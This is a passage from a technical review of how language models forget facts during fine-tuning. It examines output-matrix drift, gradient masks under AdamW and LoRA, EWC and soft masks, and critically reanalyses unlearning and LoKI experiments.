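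The training data were either one statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences. The experiments used ordinary supervised training and distillation, in which the model learns to match a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Off-policy distillation uses answers that the copy wrote in advance, and on-policy distillation uses answers that the model writes during training. One on-policy version weights each mismatch by the copy's probabilities, and the other uses the model's own.

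| Training method | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised, repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, weighted by the copy | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, weighted by the model | 31% |
| Supervised, varied examples | 46% |

In a further experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others, with either repeated statements or varied examples used at each stage. It later answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact if the other ten were taught with repeated statements, and 44% to 48% if they were taught with varied examples. The type of data used to teach the first fact made no clear difference. But repeated statements also changed the weights more, so varied examples may help partly because they lead to smaller updates.

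O'Neill and colleagues also found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, 69% of the increase in the original statement's log-probability remained. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact the model learned later. This looks like lost access, but the evidence is weaker than Zheng and colleagues', because nobody got the model to answer these questions correctly again. Training on other invented statements might also have made the original statement more likely.

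### Damage to feed-forward memories

The best-known evidence for overwriting comes from Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Including original biographies in the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

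The team first checked whether the model was no longer attending to the right words. Its attention patterns remained "remarkably stable", which made that explanation unlikely. They then trained a small feed-forward network, which had no attention, to match keys with values, and its performance collapsed in the same way. They concluded that learning about new people corrupts the associations in the feed-forward layers.

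That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stable attention patterns mean that attention still reads from the same positions, but the weights that determine what it copies from them can change. The small network shows that feed-forward memories can fail this way, but it doesn't show that they caused the transformer's failure. The experiments also didn't include a recovery test like Zheng and colleagues', so some of the associations may have survived.

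Palit and colleagues, including Zucchet, distinguish hidden facts from damaged ones. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people. For each attribute, such as hometown, each group had its own list of possible answers. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then declined slowly.

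To explain this, they split the change in each old fact's output scores into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all the first group's facts about the same attribute, and $v_a(t)$ is the part specific to fact $a$. For example, suppose a person's hometown is Boston and the model scores Boston 6, Chicago 4 and Lyon 3. If Lyon is on the second list, training may add 5 to its score for everyone. The model then answers "Lyon", but it still ranks Boston above Chicago, and subtracting the common change restores the right answer.

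When Palit and colleagues subtracted $c(t)$ from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse therefore most resembled a change in the output step, although weights in earlier layers had caused it. The slow decline more likely reflects damage to individual associations.

They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on new facts, then removed the largest component of the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix of the transformer blocks:

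$$W_{\text{edited}} = W_0 + \Delta W - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Removing the last term restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The term is a change in a single direction, so removing it is unlikely to have written thousands of separate facts back into the model. Recall of the old facts also recovered through further training when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products, probably because the shared shift kept helping the model guess the manufacturer.

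A mask on knowledge neurons can therefore prevent less of the forgetting. It may slow the damage to individual facts, but the shared shift can still come from changes to other weights. Palit and colleagues' main transformer had no feed-forward layers, and the shift came mostly from the attention weights that write into the residual stream. Versions with feed-forward layers collapsed and recovered in the same way.

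### Forgetting in the output matrix

Han and colleagues looked for the source of forgetting by freezing different groups of weights and repeating the training. This is a stronger test than measuring which weights changed most, because a large change may be harmless. They trained six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, without any of the original data, and measured how much the loss rose on English text and code.

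They divided the output matrix, the input embeddings and the transformer blocks into bands by the typical size of each weight's gradient. One model, Pythia 160M, broke down at its chosen learning rate. The table gives the share of forgetting removed in the other five models, with the change in new learning in brackets.

| Model | Output weights with the smallest gradients | Same number of block weights | Block weights with the largest gradients tested |
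|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31.4% (+5.2%) | 11.2% (+7.5%) | 56.3% (−40.7%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.7% (+2.0%) | 0.4% (+0.2%) | 43.8% (−23.8%) |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.0% (+0.1%) | 2.9% (−0.4%) | 57.0% (−13.5%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31.3% (+1.6%) | 4.4% (−0.4%) | 25.5% (−1.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51.0% (+4.4%) | 12.3% (−9.4%) | 26.8% (−36.3%) |

Freezing the low-gradient output weights removed about a third to a half of the forgetting without reducing new learning, while freezing the low-gradient input embedding weights barely reduced forgetting. In three of the models, freezing the high-gradient weights in the transformer blocks removed at least as much forgetting as freezing the output weights. However, those block weights were usually also important for learning Korean, so freezing them tended to hinder it.

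The output weights in question belong mostly to tokens that seldom appear in the new data. If $y$ is the correct next token and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$, the gradient for that token's row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\right) h$$

In Korean text, "Dublin" is hardly ever the correct next token, so the gradient for its output row is almost always $p_t h$, and each step lowers the token's score. The gradient is tiny but persistent, so AdamW still takes nearly full-sized steps. Freezing the rows of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times prevented about as much forgetting as the remedy the researchers eventually chose.

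That remedy is to raise AdamW's constant $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output matrix only. The size of a consistent step is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat v}}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

For a typical output weight with $\sqrt{\hat v} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$, this factor drops from 0.83 to 0.0005. Weights with larger gradients keep more of their step, so the model can still learn the tokens it needs.

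Across seven stable settings, with models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the remedy removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting and didn't reduce learning. The result for Pythia 410M is less certain than the others. With six training runs instead of three, the reduction in forgetting fell from 43.8% to 32.7%, and average learning was 7.0% lower than without the remedy, although the runs varied widely.

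The change has to happen during training. Removing the shared drift from the output rows afterwards reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting, apparently because other changes in those rows had compensated for it. A test that restored old weights would therefore have missed much of the output matrix's role.

Korean is an extreme case for models trained mainly on English. Under Pythia's tokenizer, the correct token at 63.2% of positions in the old text was rare in the Korean data, compared with 55.9% when the new data was code and 33.9% when it was maths. Forgetting was also greatest with Korean, followed by code and then maths. The location also changed when the researchers fine-tuned three models on instructions in English and in Korean.

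| Intervention | Forgetting removed, English instructions | Forgetting removed, Korean instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze all feed-forward layers | 28% to 45% | 8% to 48% |
| Freeze all attention layers | 7% to 17% | 16% to 43% |
| Freeze the whole output matrix | 0% to 12% | −4% to 47% |
| Raise $\epsilon$ for the output matrix | 6% to 15% | 30% to 43% |

With English instructions, the feed-forward layers had the largest effect, partly because they contain so many weights. Yet freezing all of them still left 55% to 72% of the forgetting and reduced new learning by 4% to 15%. A mask that protects only selected feed-forward units may interfere less with new learning, but it probably would not prevent most forgetting.

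For data in a new language, it would make sense to combine such a mask with protecting the output matrix. Standard LoRA already keeps that matrix fixed. When Han and colleagues allowed LoRA to train it in a Qwen model, forgetting rose 23-fold. However, models still forget with standard LoRA, so changes to the output matrix can't be the only cause.

These experiments measure loss on all kinds of words, so they don't settle how models forget facts. The answer to a factual question is often a name, and a name like "Dublin" may be rare in English medical data even when the other words are familiar to the model. The output matrix could therefore matter more for facts than the results for English instructions suggest. Remedies also don't transfer easily between settings. Freezing the bottom layers helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiments with biographies, but in Han and colleagues' main Korean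 comparison it made forgetting slightly worse and reduced learning by 11.4%.

### How far the outputs move

Other research predicts forgetting without identifying where in the model it happens. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained some versions on supplied answers and others with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own correct answers. At the same performance on the new task, the versions trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less.

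The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output distribution had moved on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The researchers also worked out which correct answers would change the image network's outputs least. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training method.

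This is consistent with an account based on location, because changes to particular weights could cause both the movement on the new task and the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism, and any mechanism would have to involve some set of weights.

But these results pose a problem for methods that simply limit changes to important weights. In the image network, the total size of the weight changes explained only 34% of the variation. Weighting the changes by Fisher information from the old task raised this to 58%. If changes were small and weights didn't interact, the Fisher-weighted total should closely track how much the outputs on the old task moved. The weaker relationship suggests that those assumptions don't hold well, even in a small network.

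A larger KL doesn't always mean more forgetting, either. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across its models, methods and datasets. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. The upper limit on forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move on the old task, and restricting movement on the new task is a reliable substitute for restricting it on the old one only when the two tasks' data are similar.

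Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented places, giving some city-like names and others random identifiers. The model had to learn the same kind of answer for both, so it probably changed by a similar amount on the new task, but the city-like names caused far more forgetting.

Limiting how far a model's outputs move from the original's can also prevent learning. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments on Qwen, a penalty that kept the outputs close removed about 96% of the forgetting but also 95% to 98% of the new learning. A mask that freezes neurons could also reduce forgetting by making the model learn less. Comparing masked and unmasked models at the same new-task performance and the same KL divergence from the original model would show whether the choice of protected neurons itself makes a difference.

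## What blocking a gradient holds fixed and what it leaves free

For plain gradient descent, a gradient mask changes the update to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g \odot M)$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $M$ has one entry per weight, 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for a trainable one. Vahedifar and colleagues write their method for image classifiers this way, with a 0 for every weight in an important filter. Under this rule, a masked weight ends training at exactly the value it started with. The optimizers that people use for language models can break that guarantee, and a unit can behave differently even when the guarantee holds.

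### The weights that make up a unit

To freeze hidden unit $i$ in a gated layer, the mask has to be 0 on row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$, row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ and column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. If the gate and up matrices have bias terms, the mask also has to be 0 on the unit's two biases.

A neuron's output column is easy to overlook because it sits in a different matrix from its input rows. *ConSense* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) freezes stable neurons in a small transformer that recognises human activities from WiFi signals, with a separate mask for each linear layer. According to its formulas, a neuron's mask covers its bias and incoming weights. Its outgoing weights count as part of the next layer's neurons, so they stay trainable unless those neurons are stable too. Applied to a language model, such a mask would fix when a unit fires but still let training change what the unit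 adds to the layer's output.

Normalisation is another leak. Most models rescale the residual stream vector before the feed-forward layer and multiply each coordinate by a trainable gain. If $\gamma$ is the list of gains and $\hat x$ the rescaled vector, a key vector $k$ gives

$$k \cdot (\gamma \odot \hat x) = (k \odot \gamma) \cdot \hat x$$

Training the gains therefore has the same effect as editing the key of every unit in the layer, frozen or not.

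A mask on weight gradients also lets the error signal pass through the unit. Earlier layers still receive gradients that depend on what the frozen unit does, so fine-tuning can change those layers in ways that turn the unit on or off to suit the new task. *Continual Learning by Three-Phase Consolidation* (Maltoni and Pellegrini, 2024) uses "gradient masking" in a different sense. It sets the error signal itself to zero for chosen output classes, so those classes contribute no gradient to any layer below.

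### What AdamW still moves

*Which the Eye Fears* (2026), which studies unusually large activations in transformers, splits an AdamW step into three parts that add up exactly:

$$\Delta\theta = \Delta\theta_{\text{stored averages}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{current gradient}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{weight decay}}$$

Setting the gradient to zero removes only the middle part.

Weight decay is usually the larger problem. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, designed AdamW so that decay is separate from the loss gradient. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\lambda\theta$ applies whatever the gradient is. With a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a decay of 0.1, a masked weight keeps this share of its value after 10,000 steps:

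$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

Each of a gated unit's three vectors shrinks by nearly 10%. The unit's output depends on their product, so a strongly active unit contributes only about $0.905^3 \approx 0.74$ of what it did before.

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to an NVIDIA model and tried to train only the new vocabulary rows. The old rows drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps even though their gradients were zero. Weight decay of 0.1 would cause this much drift if the learning rate averaged half its peak of $10^{-4}$. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, fell from 71.5% before this training to 34.0%. The team now copies the old rows before each step, restores them afterwards and checks that every bit matches.

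Low-precision arithmetic can hide this decay. In the example above, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000, while neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are about 0.4% to 0.8% apart. If the model stores its weights only in that format, rounding cancels the decay at every step. Rounding also cancels many gradient updates. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) estimates that on Qwen 3 1.7B, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ordinary bfloat16 discards typical updates to 35.2% of the feed-forward weights. Masking the gradients of those weights would therefore change little.

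When a gradient mask is applied partway through training, momentum can keep moving the masked weights. A PyTorch forum thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, shows Adam moving a weight from −2.61 to −3.19 on a step where its gradient was zero, with a learning rate of 1. Under PyTorch's default settings, a weight whose gradient had long been steady would move a further distance equal to about nine full steps after masking. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, that is 0.0009, or 4.5% of a weight of 0.02. If the mask is applied from the first step and the optimizer's averages start at zero, momentum does not move the masked weights.

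PyTorch skips a parameter entirely when its gradient is missing instead of zero. That works for whole matrices, but one unit's weights are only a row or column of a matrix. A better solution for single units comes from Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, who apply the mask to the finished update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + M \odot \Delta\theta_{\text{AdamW}}$$

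This blocks momentum and decay along with the gradient.

Masking before the optimizer can affect trainable weights too, as *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out. With Muon, an optimizer that turns each matrix's update into an approximately orthogonal matrix, it can even move the masked ones. Suppose that the upper-left weight of a small matrix is frozen. The masked gradient and the nearest orthogonal matrix are

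$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} -0.45 & 0.89 \\ 0.89 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the frozen weight moves anyway. A row or column that is entirely zero stays zero, which makes masks on whole units safer here than masks on scattered weights.

### Masks under LoRA

LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains an added matrix $BA$. Weight decay therefore shrinks $BA$ rather than $W_0$, which moves the model back towards its original weights. But $BA$ changes every unit unless it has its own mask.

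For the gate and up matrices, unit $i$'s share of the addition is row $i$ of $B$ times $A$. Standard LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so masking that row of $B$ keeps the share at zero. For the down matrix, the unit's share is $B$ times column $i$ of $A$, and $A$ starts with random values. If an engineer only masks the column, those values remain and the share becomes nonzero as soon as $B$ changes, so the engineer has to set the column to zero before masking it. With rank 16, freezing a unit of Llama 3.1 8B this way takes 48 zeros in the gradient masks instead of 12,288.

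Masks on scattered individual weights don't correspond to rows or columns of LoRA's two factors, $B$ and $A$. The model then has to compute with $W_0 + M \odot (BA)$, which requires building the full-sized update and loses some of LoRA's savings.

### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

Suppose a unit's weights stay fixed during fine-tuning. The unit has the key vector $(1, 0)$ and a ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero. On a question about Ireland's capital, the earlier layers supply the input $(2, 0)$, so the unit's activation is 2. If fine-tuning changes those layers so that the same question produces $(0.5, 1)$, the activation falls to 0.5. If the unit's value vector adds 1.5 times the activation to the score of "Dublin", it now adds 0.75 instead of 3.

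A later layer can also cancel the unit's contribution while the unit's input stays the same. If the unit adds $(0, 3)$ to the residual stream, a trainable unit in a later layer can learn to add $(0, -3)$ on the same question. Hase and colleagues' edits suggested that one layer can override another.

After Raj and colleagues fixed the leak, they trained only the new vocabulary rows on Indian-language text. Every original weight stayed the same, but the model's HellaSwag score was 50.0%, compared with 79.0% before the new tokens were added. The new tokens compete with the old ones for probability, so training their output rows can change an English answer even though the weights that produced it are unchanged. The fall to 50.0% happened without drift, which suggests that drift was not the only reason for the earlier collapse to 34.0%. Making 10% of the training text English brought the score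 back to 79.0%.

Aguilar tested the role of changing inputs directly in an eight-layer image classifier. The network first learned to recognise everyday objects, then learned to read digits while a chosen set of units, the core, stayed frozen. In one version, Aguilar cut every connection from trainable units into the core but kept those from the core to trainable units, so the trainable units could still use old features. With 70% of units frozen and the core chosen by the size of each unit's contribution, the network kept 57.33% accuracy on the old task and reached about 81% on the new one. Fine-tuning everything at a twentieth of the learning rate kept 32.56% accuracy on the old task.

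When the connections stayed in place, that core did worse than a random one of the same size, so the score was useful only when the inputs to the chosen units were protected. But cutting the connections has a drawback, because it removes signals that the frozen units used to receive. With only 40% of units frozen, the isolated core kept 18.54%, less than gently fine-tuning everything did.

It is difficult to isolate frozen units in a transformer because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Aguilar froze 40% of the hidden units in language models and found no clear difference between choosing them by contribution and choosing them at random. Aguilar's measurements suggest that attention is the largest source of changes in the frozen units' inputs. On the worst of three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would give about 0.25, Qwen 3 1.7B scored 0.577 before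 fine-tuning on 150 invented facts and 0.263 afterwards. With all attention weights frozen, the model still learned 99% of the new facts, but its score after fine-tuning rose only to 0.356, so attention accounts for only part of the drop.

Freezing can interfere with a repair. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes how replay, meaning continued training on some old data, lets later layers follow changes in earlier ones. In the example above, a trainable key could move from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 1.6)$ and restore the activation to 2 on the new input $(0.5, 1)$, but a frozen key can't. Anyone who combines a mask with replay should check that the mask isn't blocking the updates that would restore the fact.

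The choice of weights to protect can also become outdated. When Aguilar recalculated Fisher scores during fine-tuning, the selected set overlapped with the previous one by only 47% to 55% after 40 passes through the data. Lin and colleagues refresh their mask every 500 steps for this reason. But a weight that is first masked late in training is frozen at the value it has by then, including any damage from earlier updates.

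### Soft protection

A hard mask allows no change at all, even when a small one would be harmless and useful. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, puts a penalty on change instead:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the weight's value after the old task, $F_i$ is its Fisher information on that task, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty (it isn't the weight decay constant). Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

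If the new task pushes a weight with a steady gradient $g$, the weight settles where the two forces balance:

$$\theta_i - \theta_i^* = -\frac{g}{\lambda F_i}$$

With $g = 0.1$, the weight moves by 0.1 if $\lambda F_i = 1$ and by 0.001 if $\lambda F_i = 100$. A hard mask is the limit as $\lambda F_i$ goes to infinity, where the weight does not move at all.

EWC works only if the penalty for changing a weight varies between weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then on the same digits with the pixels shuffled. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network forgot less but couldn't learn the new task properly. With penalties weighted by Fisher information, it forgot less and also learned the new task. EWC also penalizes changes to attention and the earlier layers, so it limits changes to a unit's inputs, which a mask on selected units does not do.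 It needs two extra numbers per weight, or about 16 billion for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating $F$ can take as few as 200 examples, which were enough for the image networks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020).

Another option is to shrink the gradients to important units without removing them. An earlier method, in *Continual Training of Language Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2022), used hard masks on neurons inside added modules. Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, replaced the zeros with fractions:

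$$\hat g = (1 - I) \odot g$$

The importance score $I$ lies between 0 and 1 and is based on activation times gradient. Every weight in a unit gets the same score. Ke and colleagues protect units because small changes to single weights can add up. If 4,096 weights each move by 0.0001 in the direction that raises a unit's activation, and each input is 1 or −1, the activation rises by about 0.41.

Scaling down a weight's gradient slows the weight's movement but doesn't limit how far it can go, as a penalty pulling it back toward its original value would. Under plain gradient descent with a constant gradient, a factor of 0.1 means the weight takes ten times as many steps to move the same distance and do the same damage.

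Under Adam, scaling down a weight's gradient may not even slow the weight's updates. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) lists as an advantage that rescaling individual gradients does not affect the method. *Unit Scaling* (2023) specifies that each weight can have its own positive scaling factor, as long as that factor stays constant over time. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so the factor cancels. A mask entry of 0.01 can therefore leave a weight moving at almost full speed, while an entry of 0 removes the gradient's effect completely.

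*CreditFilter* (2026) lists three exceptions: gradient clipping, a large enough constant $\epsilon$, and a factor that changes during training. The effect of a changing factor fades. In the paper's calculation, multiplying gradients by 4 after 100 steps makes updates 89% larger ten steps later, but only 12% larger after 300. Scaling the finished update instead of the gradient avoids the problem, as it does for hard masks.

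Ke and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six collections of reviews and research papers in turn, then fine-tuned it on a classification task for each. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in points on the earlier tasks, and a negative number means later training improved performance on those tasks. The full method adds a contrastive loss, which pushes the model to learn features that differ from its existing ones.

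| Method | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80.77 | 1.05 |
| EWC | 79.68 | −0.01 |
| Hard masks (HAT) | 75.65 | −0.29 |
| Soft mask alone | 80.89 | −0.23 |
| Soft mask and contrastive loss | 81.91 | −0.60 |
| Same, with random importance scores | 81.15 | 0.26 |

The soft mask removed the forgetting without lowering the average score, whereas EWC lowered it by about a point. The differences are small, and the random scores also changed the contrastive loss, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. The poor result for hard masks is weak evidence about freezing a few units, because HAT confines each subject area to its own part of the network and the final tasks couldn't use the rest. The tests measured classification after more fine-tuning and didn't check whether the model could still state facts.

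### Holding the inputs fixed too

Freezing everything before a unit, including the embeddings, attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation gains, would guarantee that the same text always gives the unit the same input, and so the same activation. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers helped in their biography experiments. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the directions of the updates, this lowers an upper limit on how far the final output can shift.

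How much of the model must be frozen depends on where the unit is. Yona and colleagues' entity cells were nearly all in the early layers, so protecting those would leave most of the model trainable. Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons were mostly near the top of BERT. To protect a unit at a similar depth in Llama 3.1 8B, an engineer might have to freeze the first 28 of 32 blocks. The other four contain 872 million weights, about 11% of the model, and they could still learn to cancel the unit's output.

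A loss on activations is less drastic. It keeps the earlier layers trainable but penalises them for changing what the protected units do on a set of reference texts $R$:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \mu \sum_{x \in R}\,\sum_{i \in S} \left(h_i(x) - h_i^0(x)\right)^2$$

$S$ is the set of protected units, $h_i^0$ is a unit's activation in the original model, and $\mu$ sets the strength. Wu and colleagues' Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning includes an activation-alignment loss. The model must process the reference texts during training, and facts missing from those texts may get no protection. A high $\mu$ also prevents the model from using the protected units differently for the new task, and later layers can still override those units.

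A penalty on the model's outputs also covers those later layers, and lets the internal activations change as long as the answers stay the same. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) compared the two kinds of constraint in artificial networks. Strong EWC almost froze the internal activity but limited later learning, while a method that constrains outputs allowed moderate internal change. If the goal is only to keep the model answering "Dublin", protecting the output is more direct, although Han and colleagues' Korean experiments showed that a strong output penalty can block nearly all new learning.

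Another option is to freeze the whole original model and add new units. Aguilar did this to teach DINOv3, a vision transformer, to recognise 3D shapes from point clouds. Its accuracy on ordinary images went from 0.728 to 0.725, and its accuracy on the shapes reached 0.868. At the same high learning rate, full fine-tuning reduced image accuracy to 0.025. Bottleneck adapters with the same number of added weights left it at 0.373, so the result depends heavily on how the new parts connect to the old ones.

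## Experiments that freeze the highest-scoring weights

Two methods for language models roughly follow the argument for freezing by scoring feed-forward weights, freezing the highest-scoring ones and training some of the rest. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning, from Li and colleagues, is meant to protect general abilities while a model unlearns harmful material, and LoKI (Low-damage Knowledge Implanting), from Wang and colleagues, while a model learns a new skill. Both kept benchmark results close to the original model's, but there is little evidence that choosing which weights to freeze by score was the reason.

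### Unlearning with 80% of the weights frozen

Li and colleagues started with the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They computed SNIP scores on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, and froze the top 80% of weights in each feed-forward layer they trained. They then trained the model to give lower probability to harmful responses to 520 queries, using the loss

$$L = \max(0,\ \lambda + \ell)$$

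Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the harmful responses and $\lambda$ is 1.5. Training lowers $\ell$ to −1.5, where the loss is zero and the updates stop.

Training reaches that point early. The published formula for $\ell$ sums over the tokens in a response, but an average per token fits the results better, because the sum for a long response would already be below −1.5 before training. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 changed neither safety nor accuracy, which suggests that the average started near −1. If so, training lowered the typical probability of a harmful token only from about 0.37 to 0.22 before it stopped.

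The other settings also limited how much the model could change. One pass through 520 queries in batches of four takes about 130 steps, in which AdamW with a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ can move a weight by roughly 0.0005, or 2.6% of a weight of 0.02. Weight decay hardly matters here, since even a decay of 0.1 would shrink a frozen weight by only 0.005%. Accuracy was highest when Li and colleagues trained only a group of four feed-forward layers, around layers 8 to 12. With 80% of the weights in those layers frozen, Llama 3 8B has about 141 million trainable weights, or 1.8% of the model.

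Average accuracy on five benchmarks barely changed, falling from 57.54% to 57.51% for Llama 2 and from 61.24% to 61.18% for Llama 3. On OpenBookQA, Llama 2 dropped from 33.6% to 33.4%, which is one question out of 500. That question alone lowers Llama 2's average by 0.04 points, more than the whole reported drop of 0.03. Scores for open-ended writing also barely changed.

Five other safety methods lost between 0.09 and 0.66 points on Llama 2 without this mask, so there was little damage to prevent.

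The benchmarks also test little factual recall. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and in WinoGrande, it picks which of two options fits a blank. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge. OpenBookQA comes closest to testing recall, with questions on elementary science, but it is multiple choice. A model could forget many capitals and birthplaces without scoring lower on any of these tests.

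The unlearning was only partly successful. In one safety test, the rate of harmful answers fell from 4.08% to 1.68% for Llama 2 and from 3.60% to 1.20% for Llama 3. In the hardest test, the rates fell from 92% to 71% and from 91% to 69%, respectively. An answer counts as harmful if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so these rates do not directly measure whether the model still has the harmful knowledge. Some of the accuracy may have survived simply because training changed the model so little.

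### Scored weights against random ones

Li and colleagues repeated the unlearning on Llama 2, this time freezing randomly chosen weights. The table also includes their main run, which gave different results from the run in this comparison that froze the highest-scoring weights.

| Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy | Harmful answers in one safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.54% | 4.08% |
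| Scored weights frozen, main run | 57.51% | 1.68% |
| Scored weights frozen, comparison run | 57.85% | 1.20% |
| Random weights frozen | 57.42% | 2.16% |

Random selection scored only 0.43 points below the scored run, a loss the paper calls "considerable". Random selection finished 0.12 points below the original model, and the scored run finished 0.31 points above it. Unlearning harmful responses is unlikely to make a model better at commonsense questions, so the scored run's gain is probably noise. The two scored runs differ from each other by 0.34 points, almost as much as the scored and random runs do.

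The paper also says that random selection made the model's responses less coherent and relevant, but it does not measure this. The safety difference is also small. All the rates in this test are multiples of about 0.24 percentage points, which implies roughly 417 prompts, so 1.20% and 2.16% would be five and nine harmful answers.

Even several runs of each kind might not have shown much, because a random 80% mask protects most of the same weights. Li and colleagues chose 80% because it gave the lowest rate of harmful answers, not because it preserved the most knowledge. Their tables do not include a run that trained the same layers without a mask, so we can't tell how much accuracy the mask preserved.

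### How LoKI chooses what to train

LoKI scores the rows of $W_{\text{down}}$ on MMLU questions, then trains the same number of low-scoring rows in every layer and freezes the rest of the model, including attention and the gate and up matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, training 10% of the rows means training 409 of the 4,096 in each layer, or 188 million weights in total. Training 30% means training 563 million weights, about 7% of the model.

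Wang and colleagues split each $W_{\text{down}}$ into a trainable matrix and a frozen one, so neither momentum nor weight decay can move the frozen rows. In the first layer, the frozen rows also produce exactly the same outputs as before, because nothing earlier in the model changes. Their outputs can still change in later layers, where the inputs can change.

The choice of rows is more doubtful. Let $y_j$ be the coordinate that row $j$ computes and $z$ the right answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The row's importance score is

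$$s_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z(\alpha y_j)}{\partial y_j}\, d\alpha$$

Standard integrated gradients multiplies this integral by $y_j$ to get the row's contribution to the answer. LoKI's formula omits that factor, so it measures the answer's average sensitivity to the coordinate. It also doesn't take an absolute value, so a score can be negative.

This could put important rows among the lowest-scoring ones. Suppose $y_j = -2$ and the average gradient is −0.5. The row then contributes $(-2) \times (-0.5) = 1$ to the right answer's score, but its importance score is −0.5. LoKI could therefore select it for training ahead of a row whose importance score is zero.

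One of the paper's findings suggests that the code selects rows by their signed importance scores rather than by absolute values. The selection formula leaves this unclear because it puts a hat on the score without defining the hat. Wang and colleagues were surprised that the highest- and lowest-scoring rows were concentrated in the same layers. Signed scores would easily explain this, because a layer with widely spread scores would contain many of the most positive and many of the most negative. With absolute values, the lowest scores would be those closest to zero, and there would be less reason to expect them in the same layers as the highest.

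The selection is repeatable. Using 20 integration steps instead of 7 left 97.42% of the selected rows unchanged in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. However, this doesn't show that the ranking measures what it is meant to measure.

### Learning to call functions

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ToolACE, a dataset for teaching models to write requests to other software. They compared LoKI with LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA. DoRA adjusts the length and direction of weight vectors separately, and PiSSA starts from the largest components of the original matrices.

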